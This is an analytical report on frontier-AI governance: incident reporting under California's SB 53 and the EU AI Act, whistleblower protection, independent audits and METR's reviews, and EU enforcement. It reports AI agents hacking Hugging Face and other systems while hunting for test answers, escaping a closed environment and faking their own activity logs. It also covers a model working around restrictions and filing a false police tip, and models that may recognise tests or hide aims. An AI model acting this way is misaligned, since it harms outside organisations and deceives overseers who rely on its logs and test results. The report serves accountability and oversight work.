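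Legislators could instead require companies to report incidents that they knew or should have known about. Legislators would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable, or leave that decision to a court. The Code moves towards this standard by requiring developers to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report problems.

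In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for events such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The request came a month after the incident that showed how little the law's reporting duty covered.

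### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they had gone looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

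Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53. He was almost certainly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm, since nobody reported injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Mission Local reports that METR, a research group that OpenAI let investigate the incident, found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This happened during a test, but one designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. The state could still argue that the agents were only cheating, and that faking a few records doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That argument is less convincing because the same agents had escaped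 from a closed environment and attacked another company.

Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has a stake in the question, but the bill's text supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a covered model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred.

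New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, but it wouldn't have helped much had it been in force, because it defines an incident the same way California's does and so wouldn't have required anyone to report the hack. California can still act against OpenAI by other means. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

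In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it had to, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. One difficulty is that the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, while the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that exposed Europeans' personal data could fit, but one that only exposed test answers might not. The Act prevails where the two conflict, according to the Code's introduction to its definitions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers still contest the Act's reach.

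If the Code's five-day limit applied and Hugging Face's announcement was enough to alert OpenAI, OpenAI's report was due by 21 July, or earlier if the company already knew. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators agreed to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains "an open question".

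### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI did not formally report two other incidents to the AI Office. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other incident, agents turned a German-language website into a message board for themselves. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and notes that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an event must be to qualify.

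That uncertainty partly excuses OpenAI, but it also means that the developer is the first to judge how severe an incident is, usually before anyone outside the company knows about it. In both cases, the AI Office could ask questions only because outsiders had published what they found.

Australia had even less to rely on. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

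None of the American or European laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under SB 53, developers send ordinary incident reports to California's emergency office. The law probably didn't require a report here because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage. The Code might count the breach as a serious cybersecurity incident, but the report would go to European authorities. New York's and Illinois's rules hadn't yet taken effect. The country where the harm occurs therefore depends on the developer's goodwill, or on an authority elsewhere passing the information on. SB 53 lets California share reports with its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

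On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

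In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In the complaint that followed, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report any of this under the AI laws. A false tip injures nobody and isn't much of a cybersecurity breach, so neither SB 53 nor the Code seems to apply. But regulators would want to learn, while the consequences are still minor, that a model keeps going after it meets a restriction. A rule requiring near-miss reports would have helped more here than a shorter deadline, and it could have alerted officials to the pattern before the company finished its own review.

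### What happens to the reports

Even when a company must report an incident, the public may learn little. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. With so few developers covered, officials may have to keep the summary vague so readers can't guess which company was involved. The first summary could also omit the Hugging Face intrusion, because the office doesn't regard it as a critical safety incident. New York's first annual report is due a year later and can include anything else the state considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

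Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This has largely proved true. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Ziosi and co-authors, who are more favourable to the law, also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Members of the public can report incidents to the state too, but most cannot see what happens inside a laboratory.

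### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for disclosing dangers, or using policies or contracts to stop them. These are employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe, but need not prove, that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law.

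The whistleblower protection covers employees only if they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, but must not share a report with anyone accused in it.

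An employee who sues has to show only that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in, for example, her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other staff into silence.

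A salesperson who overheard the same warning wouldn't be a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities. Illinois's act has its own protections and internal reporting channels, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower section.

The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for firms that build on others' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. People can use the whistleblower tool anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. The Code adds little, since it mentions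 non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. The tool may help an employee in San Francisco get information to Brussels, but she would have trouble relying on European employment protections if her American employer dismissed her.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

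The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. The researchers may have given METR information that they thought it needed for its work and that OpenAI thought too sensitive to share. Without knowing what they shared and what their instructions were, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing candour. Even if the company had good grounds, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

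SB 53 might not help the three researchers. Their work may well have made them covered employees, but the statute doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they could safely tell. If OpenAI had fired them for taking a reasonable concern about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, it would have faced the demanding burden of proof. A researcher who follows the law's protected route takes her concern to a government lawyer, who may not understand it, rather than to the outside specialists most likely to know whether she is right.

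## Model evaluations and independent audits

Companies let some outside specialists conduct evaluations and audits, which people often treat as the same thing. In an evaluation, the specialists test what a model can do or how it behaves. In an audit, they check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet stated criteria.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on tasks such as open-ended research and a budget version of a contest in training small language models. METR still relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a broader pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally and the risk that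 they go rogue. That risk depends on the model, what the agents can access and who monitors them.

A regulator who has seen only the results of model tests knows little about how the company is run. The company may leave the weights on a badly protected server even though the model failed every test of hacking ability, or it may have excellent security and own a model that would be dangerous anywhere else.

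### An audit from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what a good audit of an AI developer would involve. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that could be paid to carry them out.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that software monitors every AI agent its staff use, and that a person reads each serious alert within 24 hours. Before an audit of this promise, the auditor and the company agree on the scope. If the scope includes only agents that run on released models, the auditor will never see the research models, which may be the most capable ones. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including internal use, information security and the way managers make safety decisions.

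The auditor can judge the company against its own framework, the law or the industry's best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend using all three. The choice matters because, if the company had promised only "timely" review of alerts, an auditor who checked just the framework would struggle to find a breach.

The auditor needs access to the alert records, the monitoring software and the people who run it. Some of this material would help a thief or a competitor, so a few members of the audit team might read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

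The auditor picks 200 alerts at random, rather than letting the company choose them, and finds that staff read 198 of them in time. Because this sample leaves out misconduct that never triggered an alert, the auditor also has agents carry out 50 harmless imitations of forbidden actions. The software flags 35 of them.

The finding should state separately that staff read 99 per cent of the sampled alerts on time and that the software missed 30 per cent of the planted actions. The company can correct factual errors but cannot soften the conclusion. The board and executives receive the full report, a regulator may also receive it, and the public gets a version without the sensitive details.

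An audit finding can go out of date within weeks, for example if the company gives its staff a new model that is better at hiding its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of things that change daily.

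### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same finding on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and assesses risks across the whole organisation. At level 3, she makes even fewer assumptions. At level 4, she can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change her conclusions.

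In the example, a level 1 auditor might work from alert records that the company exported for her. A level 2 auditor would search the records herself and question the engineers. A level 4 auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't running other agents elsewhere without records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers, which they define as those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They describe this level as the peak of current practice, so auditors already know how to carry out such audits. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. A leading company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and an audit of one released product would miss that model.

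Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To rule out hidden agents or secret training runs, an auditor would have to account for the company's chips and what they had computed. Ansari found that even governments have no independent technical means of checking developers' compute figures. The auditor would also need proof that the model tested was the one the company was using. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and the companies to pay for research on methods for making these checks, and the leading companies to try them out early.

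### What the law requires

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, which will be annual and begin in 2028. The auditor will largely check the company against promises it wrote itself, so Gallagher's warning about undemanding frameworks applies. The statute also leaves the developer to pay its own auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in other industries.

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but don't require them to hire any. Ziosi and co-authors conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

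The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation of models rather than audits of companies. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for serving as a reference. It may also skip it if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its Model Report.

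The second exception is realistic, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. But the developer sets the terms, and an evaluator offered a week of access and a harsh confidentiality agreement may decline. The developer could then report that nobody suitable was available. The AI Office would have to examine what the developer offered as well as how long it searched. The Office can also use its enforcement powers to evaluate a model itself.

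The British and American governments test frontier models too, through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both need a company's agreement to test a model before release, so the company can decline, delay or limit a test without breaking the law. A company that cooperates gets help from specialists who may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking.

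These agreements can give testers more access than customers get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 with the company's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. A private company might have kept such a result to itself. The incident also showed that outside testers need oversight, because testing a dangerous ability can do damage.

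### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders checked the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assessed the chance that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour without anyone knowing was "very unlikely", and that the company was "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. It concluded that the risk was low.

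Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had provided other material as well as drafts. In October 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. After feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified points but kept its conclusions.

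The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

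METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low gets weaker as models become more capable, so the safeguards have to do more to keep the risk low. A regulator who learned only that METR agreed would miss this. Similarly, an engineer might agree that a bridge is safe because only cyclists use it, even if she thinks the builder's calculations are poor, but her agreement wouldn't help anyone planning to send lorries across.

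METR had made the same distinction in May, about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI automates research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence that came after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

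On 15 October 2026 Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders would understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff. The October review predates this arrangement. METR published the first results of the new access on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

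| METR's work in 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, test of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's information, plus a small number of METR's own tests | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| October, review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| November, assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

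METR learned much more in November but could publish less of the reasoning behind its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

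Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September against relying on evaluators' judgment in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether an evaluator is competent or just friendly to the company. Publication would also let other developers copy methods that work. She accepts some redactions, but argues that when a company removes most of the important evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator almost as much as they once had to trust the company.

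### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR can be trusted as a check on Anthropic only if it is free to reach conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

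Gyges is right about authority. The claim that METR can't be a meaningful check is harder to reconcile with the unflattering review METR published in October, which Anthropic could have blocked. But one candid review doesn't show what METR would do if the next one threatened a major release. METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. METR still depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do this work.

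The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The plants had to have their emissions audited, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

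The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system. It had these features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, without warning the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

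Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

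The plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. That is a modest change relative to the usual differences between plants, but the researchers had altered only how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Because they made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

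Central payment would be the easiest part to copy for AI. Illinois could charge each covered developer a levy and pay the auditors itself, so that no auditor would lose income by reporting unfavorable findings. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also call for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and for public disclosure of financial ties.

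Randomly assigning auditors to companies works only if every auditor in the pool is good enough, and there may be only a handful of such auditors for frontier AI. It could also send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's network security, and each auditor would learn the secrets of several competitors. Standard confidentiality terms and joint teams would help, and an accreditation scheme could gradually enlarge the pool. Random assignment would do less harm here than in Hadfield and Clark's market for private regulators because auditors, unlike those regulators, don't need to compete to write the best rules.

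Repeat checks would work for only some findings. A second team could reread the 200 alerts in the hypothetical audit or plant another 50 actions, but nobody can go back and measure the probability that a model has a hidden aim. The Gujarat auditors could have measured the pollution correctly but often reported something else. METR's reviewers said openly that they weren't sure, and better incentives wouldn't have given them a way to measure misalignment.

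Auditors also need oversight over the long term. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Only a legal right of access, however, would stop a developer from ending the access of an auditor it dislikes.

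### What test results can prove

Even an honest auditor with full access has to draw conclusions from tests, which show only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has that ability, but one that fails may have it too. The testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions, or the model could have failed on purpose.

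The number of test runs also limits how far an evaluation can rule out rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in none of *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Had it seen none, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7 per cent. Testers would need some 30,000 runs without the behaviour to lower that limit to one in 10,000, and a company's agents may run far more often than that in a week. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

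Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. METR measures models' "time horizon", which is based on how long the tasks they can complete take people. In January 2026, one of the measure's main creators wrote for METR (2026) that the horizon had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold between one annual audit and the next. The same researcher warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Legislators would do both if they wrote a time horizon in hours into a statute.

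The hardest claims to test concern a model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters, such as bias or whether a model has a certain ability, but object to using them as proof that something is absent. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the related concern that a model that recognises tests may make the results of the company's alignment assessment look better than they should.

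How much a pass is worth depends on how often a deceptive model would pass. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has a dangerous hidden aim, and *h* the chance that such a model passes. If a model without such an aim always passes, then after a pass

chance of a hidden aim = *ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and that a non-deceptive model always passes the test. If a deceptive model would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception only to 9.1 per cent. If it would pass 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 2.2 per cent. If it always recognises the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Testers rarely know how often a deceptive model would pass, which is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for how safe a model is.

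Looking inside a model could make deception harder to hide. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity, caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. At that rate, a million honest answers would still produce 10,000 false alarms. The researchers also needed access to the model's internals, which current rules don't give independent evaluators. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to close the gap alone. They propose adding them to the voluntary access that evaluators already get, and want legal texts to limit reliance on behavioural evidence.

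These limits affect the parties to a legal dispute differently. An attorney general can rely on a few well-documented successes to show that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, but a developer can't prove that its model lacked such a capability, or a hidden aim, by listing many failed attempts to find one. Either side must also show that the testers used the version of the model at issue, with similar tools and safeguards, at about the right time. If a company claims only that risk is "low", the claim may be too vague to disprove. Cotra finds current company claims about loss of control too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or refute cleanly.

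Legislators could partly address this by asking auditors to certify narrower statements. A court can examine a statement such as "The software flagged 35 of 50 planted actions in March," and a second auditor can check it. An auditor who concludes that "the company manages catastrophic risk adequately" should label this as a judgment and explain what would change it.

Weak audits may be worse than none, because a certificate can reassure people who would otherwise have stayed alert. Gujarat's old audit system had roughly this effect, producing official reports of clean air around dirty factories, and the remedy was to repair the audits. METR's May review, despite its limits, caught a counting error, and Anthropic was expected to revise its public report after METR's comments. The October review showed outsiders that Anthropic's evidence was weaker than its conclusion. Neither review could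 establish that the models were safe, but each identified specific gaps that a regulator with the power to demand documents could pursue.

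## Investigations, orders and fines

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand documents from developers since 2 August 2026. It can also examine the models themselves, and the Commission can take a model off the market and fine its developer. In the United States, state attorneys general investigate developers but must ask a court to penalize them. The fines in state AI laws are much smaller than the EU's, and several attorneys general have relied on older consumer laws instead.

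### Documents and access to models

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office uses its formal powers only when private talks with a developer don't resolve a case. The mildest of these powers is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documents a developer must already keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

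If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without suspecting a particular breach, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, because the developer could use them to read the test questions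 and train the model to pass.

METR's access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine. But the Commission may struggle to find evaluators who are both qualified and independent, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working with the companies that build them. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners and staff. The rules don't automatically exclude experts who have worked with developers, but the developer under examination can object to them.

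### Orders and binding commitments

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The term "request" is misleading because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The list of duties covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and the representatives that non-European developers must appoint, but omits Article 55, on systemic risk, security and incident reporting. Suppose the AI Office learns from a developer's documents that the company protects its model's weights badly. The Office could request better protection as a way of reducing risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern", but it could take the model off the market just by showing that this was necessary and appropriate. A court would probably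 expect the Commission to try the milder measure first, even though the text makes it harder to use. The Commission could still fine the company for breaching Article 55.

A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office. For instance, it might promise never to test a model's hacking ability on a machine with internet access. The Commission can make the promise legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by agreeing to change their behaviour without admitting they broke the law.

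Binding commitments suit a fast-moving technology because they take less time than a contested decision and can turn a broad standard, such as "adequate" security, into a precise rule for one company. However, the developer proposes the terms and knows better than the Commission which promises will be easy for it to keep. The procedural rules offer some protection by letting the Commission reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

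The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The percentage is lower than the 6 per cent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4 per cent in the EU's data protection law.

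Commentaries disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model. Christoph gives it as 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets the same 3 per cent maximum for refusing information, supplying misleading information and denying access as it does for breaches of the Act's other duties. Christoph's figures match those in a different article, on misleading national authorities, and may have come from there.

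The difference could affect whether a company hands over incriminating documents. Under the lower figure, a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined at most €300 million for refusing to provide them, but up to €900 million for the breach they might reveal, so it would have a reason to refuse. Under the actual text, the maximum is €900 million in both cases, and refusing could also lead to an evaluation.

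Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and takes account of commitments under the Code of Practice. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

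The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total normally can't exceed ten. The Commission can therefore still fine a developer after it retires the model.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The title recalls EU competition law, under which the Commission can't fine a company for ignoring a "simple" request until it has adopted a formal decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar approach for AI developers, who would receive a second request before risking a fine for not replying. Article 101 doesn't mention a second request, so companies may not be entitled to one.

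Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions, but she wouldn't name them. Others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety advice from outsiders
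- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or to answer informal questions. A missing summary is easy to prove, since an official only has to check the company's website. Whether a developer gives evaluators enough access is a matter of judgment, so officials may ask further questions before any penalty.

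Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

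According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question matters beyond these two cases because a company can't report incidents it can no longer detect.

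The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December, although Euronews wrote in October that the EU was investigating them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though lawyers doubt that the Act applies to such research.

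### Staff, and the example of the Digital Services Act

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as telling a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff. Just over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. If 15 companies face the systemic-risk duties, the upper end of the Code's drafters' estimate, the unit has fewer than three people for each company. A developer can assign more lawyers than that to a single request. The unit's staff also have to read safety frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents, talk to developers and prepare evaluations.

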